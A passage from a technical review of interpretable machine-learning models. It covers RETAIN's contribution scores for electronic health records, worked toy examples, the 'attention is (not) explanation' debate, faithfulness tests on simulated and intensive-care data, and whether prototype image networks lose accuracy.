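$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \mathbf{W}\big(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

The contribution scores and the constant $b$ therefore add up exactly to the logit. The last factor, the input value, matters for inputs other than zeros and ones. With a laboratory value of 7.2, the contribution is 7.2 times the expression before that factor.

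Contributions are in logits, so a contribution of 1 multiplies the odds of the disease by about 2.7, and one of −1 divides them by the same factor. A given contribution changes the risk by more percentage points when the rest of the record puts the risk near 50%, where the sigmoid is steepest. The constant alone determines the risk when the contributions sum to zero.

The derivation treats $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ as fixed numbers, although the recurrent networks computed them from the same codes. The fact that the scores add up therefore does not show that they are faithful.

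### A patient with two codes

An invented patient has two visits on record, with code A in the first and code C in the second. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, embeddings have two coordinates instead of 128. The output weights are $\mathbf{W} = (2, 0)$ and the constant is zero. Both visits have $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta} = (0.5, 0.5)$.

| Code | Embedding | Multiplied by β | Multiplied by W | Contribution (multiplied by α) |
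|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, visit 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C, visit 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The logit is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a risk of 62%. The five steps give the same logit, since they produce the context vector (0.25, 0), and multiplying it by $\mathbf{W}$ gives 0.5.

Both visits have the same visit-level attention, so they would look equally important in a chart of $\alpha$ alone. The chart would not show that code A raises the risk and code C lowers it, or that A's effect is twice as large as C's. Choi and colleagues also note that $\alpha$ shows which visit is influential but not why.

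The sign of a contribution can also change with the context. If the second visit had $\boldsymbol{\beta} = (-0.5, 0.5)$, code C would contribute +0.5 instead of −0.5, and the risk would be 82%. The effect of a code in RETAIN is therefore specific to one visit of one patient, unlike the effect of a risk factor in logistic regression, which a doctor could look up in a table.

### A heart-failure patient

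Choi and colleagues illustrate the scores with one patient from their test set. The record covers visits from day 0 to day 350, and doctors diagnosed heart failure on day 354. For a long time the patient came in with skin problems, including a benign growth and skin lesions that were removed. Later, doctors also recorded an irregular heartbeat (cardiac dysrhythmia), heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries.

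RETAIN put the patient's risk of heart failure at 24.7%, about twice the share of heart-failure patients in the study's data (3,884 with heart failure and 28,903 without). It attributed most of its prediction to the recent cardiac codes and almost none to the old skin codes. This agrees with medical knowledge, but it is only one example, and the researchers selected it.

They then reversed the order of the visits, putting the heart problems first and the skin problems last. The cardiac codes still raised the risk, but by less, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. The logit fell from about −1.11 to −2.31. Reversing the visits changes neither the codes' embeddings nor the output weights, so this whole drop came from $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. A logistic regression on code counts would predict the same risk for both orders. The experiment confirms that RETAIN uses the order of visits,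 but it can't show that 9.0% is right, because nobody knows the reversed patient's true risk.

In another test, Choi and colleagues added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, which both treat an irregular heartbeat, to the original record from day 219 onward. The risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165, a drop of about 0.17 in the logit. The drugs had negative contributions, especially toward the end of the record. They also reduced the contributions of the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit. Those two codes had not changed, but the new drug codes changed the weights that multiply them.

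RETAIN learned which records tend to come before a diagnosis of heart failure, not how prescribing a drug affects a patient. The result therefore doesn't support Choi and colleagues' suggestion that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure.

### Adding the time between visits

RETAIN's basic formulas use the order of the visits but not their dates, so they treat a gap of a day and a gap of a year the same. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues address this by extending each embedding with a number for the date, but only in the input to the recurrent networks that produce the weights. The context vector still uses the original embeddings, so time can change how much a code counts while the exact sum still holds. Using the logarithm of the days since the first visit raised the AUC by 0.003.

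In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) tested two time-aware versions of RETAIN because, they argue, two heart attacks may have different implications depending on how far apart they are. One version adds the days since the first visit to the inputs, and the other adds the days since the previous visit. The models predicted death among 7,537 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. With diagnosis codes alone, both versions and ordinary RETAIN had an AUC of 0.82.

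The dataset was probably poorly suited to showing a benefit. Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024) report in *TA-RNN* that 70% of the patients in their MIMIC-III data, also 7,537 people, have only two visits. Rongali and colleagues removed each patient's last visit before making a prediction, so for most patients the model would have had a single visit and no gap between visits to learn from.

TA-RNN, the model of Al Olaimat and Bozdag, builds the gap into the visit's data. For a gap of length $e$, it computes a vector with one number for each coordinate $n$ of the visit's vector:

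$$TE(e, n) = \begin{cases} \sin\big(e / E_{\max}^{2n/d}\big) & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \\ \cos\big(e / E_{\max}^{2n/d}\big) & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

Here $E_{\max}$ is the longest gap in the data and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The waves have different lengths, so gaps of different lengths produce different patterns. The model adds this vector to the visit's measurements and uses one recurrent network instead of two to produce both kinds of attention.

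With these changes, TA-RNN no longer provides an exact explanation. After the context vector, it applies a layer with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the logit is no longer a sum over the inputs. It also mixes a time value into each input. Al Olaimat and Bozdag instead interpret the model through its attention weights. In their study of patients with mild cognitive impairment, the model predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease by the next visit. For patients with six visits, the fifth and sixth usually got the most weight, and four cognitive and functional measures stood out among the features. TA-RNN's feature weights pass through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so they can show that a memory test got a large weight but not whether its result raised or lowered the predicted risk.

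### Removing the visit-level weight

AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel (2022), in *PredictPTB*, simplified RETAIN to predict preterm birth from the records of 222,436 deliveries. They consider $\alpha$ redundant because $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ already contains information about each visit's importance, so their model keeps only $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. The contribution formula then loses its first factor:

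$$\omega_{j,k} = \mathbf{W}\big(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

The formulas partly support removing $\alpha$. Each $\alpha_j$ lies between 0 and 1, so the product $\alpha_j \boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ stays within the range of tanh, and one network could learn to produce it directly. But the weights $\alpha$ also sum to one, which keeps the context vector from growing just because a patient has many visits, and PredictPTB has no such limit. In the toy patient, removing $\alpha$ would double both contributions and raise the risk from 62% to 73%.

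PredictPTB also computes the embedding by passing the sum of the code vectors through a nonlinear function such as ReLU or a sigmoid, but AlSaad and colleagues derive the contributions as if the embedding were still a plain sum. With ReLU and no constant in the embedding, code C's vector (−1, 0) would become (0, 0), so the code would have no effect on the logit, but the formula would still assign it a contribution of −1. The contributions therefore may not add up to the logit in the model as AlSaad and colleagues describe it.

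### Letting users edit the record

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) is a visual tool for medical experts to explore the model's predictions. Edward Choi and Jimeng Sun of the original RETAIN team helped build it. The tool shows each patient's visits as a row of boxes, red where the codes raised the risk and blue where they lowered it. Users can add or delete codes and move visits to other dates, and the model then recalculates the risk and the contributions to it.

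The model behind the tool, RetainEX, differs from RETAIN in three ways. Its recurrent networks run in both directions, so the weights for the latest visit can depend on the patient's history. It also uses the time since the previous visit, $\Delta t$ in days, in three forms:

$$\Delta t, \qquad \frac{1}{\Delta t}, \qquad \frac{1}{\log(e + \Delta t)}$$

For a gap of a week, the number of days, its reciprocal and the logarithmic form are 7, 0.14 and 0.44. For a gap of 180 days, they are 180, 0.006 and 0.19. The reciprocal separates short gaps well but is almost zero for long ones, while the logarithmic form falls more slowly. As in Choi and colleagues' appendix, the time values affect only the attention weights.

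The remaining change lets users correct the contributions themselves. RETAIN uses the same embeddings to compute the attention weights and to form the context vector, so changing one code's embedding would also disturb the weights of other codes and visits. RetainEX has a separate embedding matrix for each purpose. When a user asks for some contributions to rise and others to fall, the program adjusts only the matrix behind the context vector and reduces

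$$\exp(-s_{pos} + s_{neg})$$

where $s_{pos}$ is the sum of the contributions that should rise and $s_{neg}$ the sum of those that should fall. This takes 10 to 20 small training steps and less than a second.

Kwon and colleagues trained the model on Korean health insurance records. In a case study, a fictional analyst examines a patient who developed heart failure although the model had predicted a risk of only 0.076. The record contained hypertension and aspirin, but also injuries to the head, leg and body, followed by painkillers at the next two visits. The analyst deletes the injuries and the related drugs, moves the later visits closer together, and asks for higher contributions from four codes, including hypertension. These changes raise the predicted risk to 0.600.

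The case study can't establish the analyst's conclusion that unrelated medical events make heart failure harder to predict, because all three changes were made at once. One of them also instructs the program to raise the contributions, which increases the predicted risk whatever caused the original error.

Correcting the model for one patient also affects others, because the model uses the same hypertension embedding for every patient with a hypertension code. Kwon and colleagues report that retraining on one or two patients raised the average predicted risk in a test set from 0.812 to 0.814, which they count as better performance. This is an improvement only if the patients in that set had the disease, since raising the predicted risk for healthy patients makes the error larger.

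Readers can infer little about what a drug does from its contribution to RETAIN's prediction. Bisoprolol and aspirin, which doctors often prescribe to treat or prevent heart disease, were among the codes that raised the predicted risk of heart failure most. In Choi and colleagues' example, two other kinds of heart medication lowered it. A drug code can be a sign that a patient has heart disease or that someone is treating it, and the model may learn either association.

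Two medical experts who advised on the tool doubted that clinicians would want so much detail. Showing a contribution for every code gives doctors more to check and could slow their decisions. The experts preferred a program that highlights a few visits worth discussing and shows the reasons on request. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the full tool suits researchers better and that clinicians need a simpler version.

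### RETAIN as an encoder for language models

Researchers at the University of Kansas have used RETAIN as a component of larger systems that also process doctors' notes. *RePrompT* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Ross and colleagues, 2026) passes RETAIN's context vector through a linear layer to produce soft prompts for a small Llama model. Soft prompts are extra vectors that a language model receives alongside the vectors representing its text. They correspond to no words, so training can adjust them freely. Training changes RETAIN and the added linear layers but leaves the Llama model fixed. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the text input, which summarizes the patient's codes and hospital discharge notes.

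In *RASPER*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) still use RETAIN to produce soft prompts but change how the system summarizes the notes. They train the summarizing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its summary leads to a better prediction. This should make the summary keep details that the codes don't already supply.

Both systems use RETAIN to condense a long list of codes into a useful vector, not for its readable contribution scores. The language model computes the final prediction from both the soft prompts and the text, so those scores no longer add up to the logit.

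RETAIN still does well as an encoder against newer designs. In RePrompT, it predicted hospital readmission better than an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) or a transformer, with the transformer doing worst. RETAIN also did better than the other encoders tested in RASPER. Removing the encoder from RASPER lowered the AUC for readmission on MIMIC-III from 0.704 to 0.661, more than removing any other component, while in RePrompT the same step lowered it only from 0.688 to 0.676. The drop was probably smaller in RePrompT because its text summaries include the codes, so the language model still receives them without RETAIN, whereas RASPER's summaries come from the notes alone.

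## What RETAIN's contribution scores show

RETAIN's contribution scores add up exactly to the logit, but only for one particular set of attention weights. Choi and colleagues derive the scores by keeping $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ fixed "as the attention of doctors". In the working model, two recurrent networks compute these weights from the same codes, so changing a code in one visit can change $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ for that visit and all earlier ones. It can also change $\alpha$ for every visit, because the $\alpha$ weights sum to one.

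Calculus separates the two routes by which a code affects the logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{j,k}} = \underbrace{\alpha_j \mathbf{W}\big(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]\big)}_{\text{the code's own term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m} \left[\frac{\partial \alpha_m}{\partial x_{j,k}}\, \mathbf{W}(\boldsymbol{\beta}_m \odot \mathbf{v}_m) + \alpha_m \mathbf{W}\Big(\frac{\partial \boldsymbol{\beta}_m}{\partial x_{j,k}} \odot \mathbf{v}_m\Big)\right]}_{\text{the code's effect on the weights}}$$

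The contribution score contains the code's own term and leaves out its effect on the weights.

### A code that scores zero and lowers the risk

The invented patient with code A in visit 1 and code C in visit 2 had a risk of 62%. Suppose a doctor adds code B, whose embedding is (0, 1), to visit 2. The network that computes $\alpha$ then raises the weight of visit 2 from 0.5 to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for visit 1, while $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ stays at (0.5, 0.5) for both visits.

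| Code | Value before α | Contribution without B | Contribution with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, visit 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C, visit 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| B, visit 2 | 0 | (absent) | 0 |
| Logit | | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Risk | | 62% | 44% |

B's contribution is 0, because the output weights (2, 0) multiply B's only nonzero coordinate by zero. Yet adding B lowered the risk by 18 percentage points. A doctor reading the scores would conclude that B was irrelevant and that C had become more important.

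The scores correctly divide the sum RETAIN computed from the full record, but they don't show what the risk would be if a code were absent, which is often what the doctor wants to know. For example, when Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to a real patient's record, part of the drugs' effect appeared in the scores of other codes.

How much this matters depends on how much each code affects the weights. Anyone with the trained model can measure that by deleting a code, rerunning the model and comparing the change in the logit with the code's score. The check is quick, since RETAIN processed its whole heart-failure test set of about 4,900 patients in 0.63 seconds. Jin and colleagues recommend such checks for explanations of medical models in general.

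*Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (2023), a case study on patients with bleeding in the brain, uses a version of this test for whole groups of features. The test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with random values and measures how far the AUC falls, then does the same with the lowest-ranked features. If the explanation is good, the AUC falls a lot when the top features are replaced and only a little when the bottom ones are.

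Deletion has weaknesses too. If either of two codes alone would produce a high predicted risk, deleting one at a time makes both look unimportant. The result also depends on how the tester removes an input. Some of the published tests covered in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* delete the input, some replace it with a baseline value, and one starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels.

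### The dispute over attention weights

The wider debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with models that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) list the RETAIN paper among those claiming that attention makes a model interpretable. They argue that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each input's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

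Jain and Wallace's main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word, which is then multiplied by that word's attention weight. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and with the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

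Average agreement between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and between attention weights and deletion from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and deletion generally agreed much better with each other. Jain and Wallace suspect the recurrent network causes the low agreement, because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, but a heat map assigns that state's weight to a single word. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the weighted sum, agreement with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

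Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights change the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but they found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same output. They argue that the two words cannot both be chiefly responsible, so neither heat map explains the prediction.

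Hospital discharge summaries were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in those summaries are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the agreement results convincing but reject the argument from alternative weights. Training fits the attention layer and the other layers to each other, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without any model that would produce them. It is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, because a typical movie review in the data has 179 words and the classifier reduces them to one number. They also hold that attention can be one explanation among several, so a second explanation doesn't make the original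 false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that keep the model intact. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the model. On the diabetes task, this lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. On two sets of news articles, F1 fell by less than 0.01. Attention weights can hardly explain the predictions of a model that does almost as well without them, so they dropped the news articles from their later tests.

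In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word alone. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 of 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

They also trained complete rival models to copy the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. For movie reviews, one rival had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original's, with very different weights. The simple network scored 0.700 with that rival's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. Rival weights also worked poorly in the simple network on the diabetes task, but that comparison is weaker because the rival itself predicted worse than the original.

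I take the two papers to be closer than their titles suggest, in that both find equally accurate predictions with different attention. 

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also conclude that their rival models should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation.

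Later work has not settled the matter. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and often got the same prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and cites a review in which Bibal and colleagues say the answer depends on the task.

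*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a language model not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the model's average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.012 when it avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it. Attention weights show where information can flow, but here they did not show what the model did with that information.

### The same tests on clinical notes

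*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiments on doctors' notes. It used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III and the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. The tasks included predicting readmission, death within a year and complications after surgery.

The agreement between attention and gradients averaged 0.24 to 0.49 with an LSTM, depending on the task and the outcome, and 0.55 to 0.89 with a model that processed each word separately. In both kinds of model, however, the attention weights could in most cases be replaced with very different ones without changing the prediction.

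Jain and colleagues added a test with weights that have a clear meaning. They trained a logistic regression on word counts, took the size of each word's coefficient, and passed these numbers through softmax to get attention weights. They then used these weights in the LSTM, either only at test time or throughout training. The table gives the AUC for four of the tasks:

| Model | Readmission | Death within a year | Knee complications | Hip complications |
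|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| LSTM without attention | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Same, regression weights at test time | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| LSTM trained with regression weights | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Attention clearly helps the model on these tasks, but the regression weights worked about as well as the learned ones, even though the two sets often differed considerably. For one patient, the two sets would have highlighted different words for a doctor, but the predicted risk was 0.798 with the learned weights and 0.800 with the regression weights.

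### Which objections apply to RETAIN

The complaint about mixed hidden states mostly does not apply to RETAIN. Each visit's embedding is a plain sum over its own codes, so a weight on the first visit applies only to that visit's codes. Jin and colleagues object that RETAIN's weights measure the importance of intermediate representations rather than of the inputs. This is true of a chart of $\alpha$ alone, but the contribution scores are assigned to individual codes.

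RETAIN computes the weights, however, with recurrent networks that mix information from several visits. So it resembles Jain and Wallace's simple model in what it adds up, but it computes the weights more like their LSTM does. The good agreement Jain and Wallace found for the simple model may therefore not hold for RETAIN.

Jain and Wallace's gradient test would not reveal the problem either, because they hold the attention weights fixed, just as Choi and colleagues do when they derive the contribution scores. For a code present in the record, the fixed-attention gradient of RETAIN's logit equals the contribution score, so the two would agree perfectly whatever the model had learned. Both would give code B in the invented patient a score of zero. Deleting the code and recomputing the attention weights is more informative, since it would show B's full effect of −0.75.

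The argument from alternative weights does apply to RETAIN. Suppose a patient has three visits whose codes add up to 2, −1 and 0.5 before the model applies $\alpha$. Weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give a logit of 0.5, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Visit 1 makes the largest contribution under the first set of weights, at 0.9, but contributes only 0.1 under the second, where visit 3 makes the largest contribution, at 0.45.

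Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies here. A trained RETAIN model produces only one of these sets for a given record, and the scores correctly describe the sum it computed. The alternatives matter in practice if two training runs produce equally accurate models with different scores for the same patient. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the LSTM's attention on the diabetes task could vary a good deal between runs that differed only in their random starting values. A hospital could check RETAIN the same way, by training it several times and comparing the top codes in each explanation.

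### Simulated data with a known answer

In real records, nobody knows which observations a correct explanation should include. For *What went wrong and when?* (2020), Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues therefore simulated data in which they chose which observations mattered. They compared RETAIN with several post-hoc methods, including their own, FIT (Feature Importance in Time).

FIT scores an observation by how much of the latest change in a prediction it accounts for. Let $P_{t-1}$ and $P_t$ be the model's predicted probabilities before and after the measurements at time $t$ arrive. Let $P_S$ be its prediction when, of those new measurements, it gets only the ones for a chosen feature or group of features $S$. The score is

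$$I = \text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) - \text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_S)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The left term is the total change in the prediction at time $t$. The right term is the change left unexplained when the model receives only the chosen new value and a generative model fills in the others. If a new blood pressure reading accounts for the whole change, the right term is zero and the reading gets the highest possible score.

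Each of the three simulated datasets has three features that vary over time:

- In the spike data, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one feature and stays there. Only that spike counts as important.
- In the state data, a hidden state decides which of two features determines the label. The relevant feature counts as important only at the moment when the state changes.
- The switch data follow the same rule with three states and smoother curves.

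The table shows each explanation method's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks an important observation above an unimportant one. Augmented occlusion replaces an observation with another value of the same feature from the data. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. LIME fits a simple linear model around the case.

| Method | Spike | State | Switch |
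|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.942 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.510 | 0.521 |

On the state and switch data, RETAIN did about as well as guessing, as did most of the other methods. This may be partly because the test treats only the moment of change as important. If one feature determines the label for 20 time steps, a faithful explanation of the prediction at step 15 could reasonably mark that feature's value at step 15 as important, but the test counts this as a mistake. FIT measures change, so the definition suits it. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that attention and gradient methods can find the right feature in each state but keep marking it after the change.

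The definition is probably not the whole reason. An explanation that marked the relevant feature at every time step and nothing else would mark all the important observations and about a third of the unimportant ones. An important observation would then score higher than a random unimportant one two times in three and tie with it one time in three, for an AUC of about 0.83. On the state data, FIT's AUC is 0.798 and RETAIN's is only 0.510, so RETAIN's scores must also have missed the right feature much of the time.

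RETAIN's result on the spike task is worse and harder to interpret. The model averaged 0.249, with a large standard deviation of 0.168, and usually ranked the decisive spike below ordinary observations. The other methods all scored above 0.92, but they explained a separate recurrent network that had an AUC of 0.99 on the task. RETAIN explains its own predictions, and the discussion of the results does not include their accuracy. If RETAIN had not learned to react to the spike, a faithful explanation would rank the spike low.

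The type of data may also have hurt RETAIN, because its contribution scores are proportional to the input values. In the spike data, one irrelevant feature trends strongly upward, and its large values could raise its contribution scores even if its coefficients were small.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also tested intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, where it is not known which observations truly matter. For each method, they replaced the 50 observations it ranked highest with the previous measurement and recorded how far the AUC for predicting death fell. The drop was 0.133 for FIT and 0.032 for RETAIN, the smallest of any method. They describe this as the drop in the black-box model's performance. If that model was the same recurrent network for every method, the test shows that RETAIN's scores are a poor explanation of a model other than RETAIN, which the scores were never meant to explain.

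RETAIN's clear advantage was speed. For 200 intensive-care patients, it computed its scores in 0.45 seconds, while FIT took about 353 seconds.

### Two patients in intensive care

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, compared 14 explanation methods on the task of predicting, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. Each full record covers seven days, with 2,016 time steps and 231 features. They judged the methods by looking at heat maps for two patients, chosen because both had complete records and more than one period of failure.

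RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time, unlike those of several other methods, but they covered such a narrow range that it was hard to tell important features from unimportant ones. High scores also tended to appear only after the failure had begun, when nearly every feature got one, so they would be of little use as a warning.

Two patients are too few to show how often this happens. Yadav and Subbian also note that Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN for separate visits, not for continuous monitoring as in this task. The narrow range may come partly from the softmax. The average $\alpha$ is about 0.019 over 54 visits but about 0.0005 over 2,016 time steps, which makes the contributions much smaller unless most of the weight falls on a few steps.

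The late scores may also come from how the researchers drew the map. RETAIN produces a new set of contributions for every prediction, but Yadav and Subbian show one map for the whole stay. If that map shows the contributions to a prediction made at the end of the week, high scores after the failure are not surprising. To find out whether RETAIN gives a useful warning, they would need to compute the scores using only the record available in the hours before each failure.

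## Whether prototype networks lose accuracy

A prototype layer restricts how a network can reach its answer, and people usually expect such a restriction to reduce accuracy. The general arguments for and against this expectation are inconclusive for images, so the best evidence comes from experiments that train the same backbone with and without prototypes.

### The general arguments

The argument for a loss is short. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that an unrestricted design can produce, and $\mathcal{G}$ the part of that set that people can interpret. For any measure of error $L$,

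$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L(g) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)$$

because every model in $\mathcal{G}$ is also in $\mathcal{F}$. A constraint can leave the best available fit unchanged or make it worse, but it can't improve it.

The inequality is certain, but it applies to real networks only if the interpretable models are a subset of the others, training finds the best model in each set, and $L$ is the error people care about. ProtoPNet replaces its backbone's final layers with its own, so it can compute some functions that the original network cannot. Gradient descent rarely finds the best weights for either network, and it reduces the error on training photographs, while users care about new ones. With only about 30 training photographs per species, a large network can memorize accidental details, and a constraint that prevents this may raise its accuracy on the test photographs.

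Cynthia Rudin made the opposite case in 2019, in an article urging people to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The argument relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} L(f') + \epsilon \,\}$$

If many different models do about equally well on the same data, people can probably interpret at least one of them.

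This assumes that interpretable models are scattered among the accurate ones. If one near-best model in a thousand were interpretable, a random sample of 10,000 near-best models would almost certainly contain one. But if no interpretable model comes within the margin, the set contains none, however large it is. Someone would also have to find the interpretable model, and nobody can list the Rashomon set of a deep image classifier. Even Proto-RSet searches only the final-layer weights of a network that already has prototypes. Interpretability is also a matter of degree for image classifiers, since prototype networks keep an opaque backbone.

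### ProtoPNet and its matched baselines

Chen and colleagues trained each backbone with and without the prototype layers on the same cropped and augmented bird photographs. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, which varied little (standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points):

| Backbone | Baseline | ProtoPNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
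| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet raised accuracy for the two weakest baselines and lowered it for the four stronger ones. The average difference is −0.8 points, but the loss is about 3 points for the best baseline, which is where someone choosing a network would start. With ResNet-152, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which means almost a fifth more mistakes. Participants in the HIVE study said they would give up more than that, 6.2 points, for an explanation when identifying birds. On photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy differed from the baselines' by at most 3 points.

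Accuracy drops when the network has to find the bird in the whole photograph. The DenseNet-161 version fell from 80.1% on cropped photographs to 75.7% on full ones. On full photographs, the DenseNet-121 version scored 74.4% and the VGG19 version 72.7%. Chen and colleagues added the logits of these three networks, and the combined network reached 80.8%. A similar combination on cropped photographs reached 84.8%, which they describe as on par with some of the best deep models.

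Chen and colleagues compared three combined ProtoPNets mainly with individual published models, when they should have used three combined baselines. Combining networks usually raises accuracy, whether or not they have prototypes, because networks make partly different mistakes and the others can outvote one network's error. If three networks were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Real networks share many mistakes and gain less. Even with this advantage, the combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8% on full photographs, below the 84.1% of B-CNN, an opaque network, and the 86.5% of MA-CNN, which highlights parts of the image but has no prototypes. Combining networks also lengthens the explanation, since three ProtoPNets have 6,000 prototypes, 30 for each species.

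### Choosing a model on the test photographs

Carloni's complaint that the original experiments chose models on the test photographs applies to later networks too. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that there is no separate validation set in the published code for ProtoPNet or for the later image classifiers based on it that the paper examined. A validation set is a group of labeled images that researchers hold back from training and use to choose between versions of a model, so that the test images remain new.

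Suppose a team without a validation set trains 20 equally good versions of a network, so that their test scores differ only by luck. If the team reports the highest score, it overstates the network's accuracy. This bias would largely cancel in a comparison with baselines chosen in the same way, but prototype networks have more settings to try, which gives them more chances of a high score by luck.

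*This Looks Better than That* (2024) makes it possible to estimate this bias. It introduced ProtoPNeXt, a common software framework for prototype networks, and used it to test whether newer designs were better or just better tuned. The researchers held back 10% of the training photographs as a validation set. They then ran automatic searches that chose the settings for each training run based on the results of earlier runs. Each search used 12 days of graphics-card time.

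The table shows accuracy on full bird photographs. "Chosen on validation" is the test accuracy of the version that did best on the validation set, and "chosen on test" is the highest test accuracy of any version.

| Backbone | Baseline | Original ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| VGG19 | 71.3% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
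| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

Choosing on the test photographs added 0.2 to 2.1 points, about one point on average. This is enough to matter when papers claim improvements of a point or two, but too little to explain most of the differences in the table.

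### How much of the gap was poor tuning

The original ProtoPNet was less accurate than its baseline on four of these backbones, but tuning avoided a large part of this loss. The tuned version removed all of the 4.6-point gap on DenseNet-161, a little over half of the 3.6-point gap on ResNet-34, and about a third of the 4.2-point gap on DenseNet-121. On VGG16, where the original trailed by only 0.6 points, the tuned version was well ahead of the baseline.

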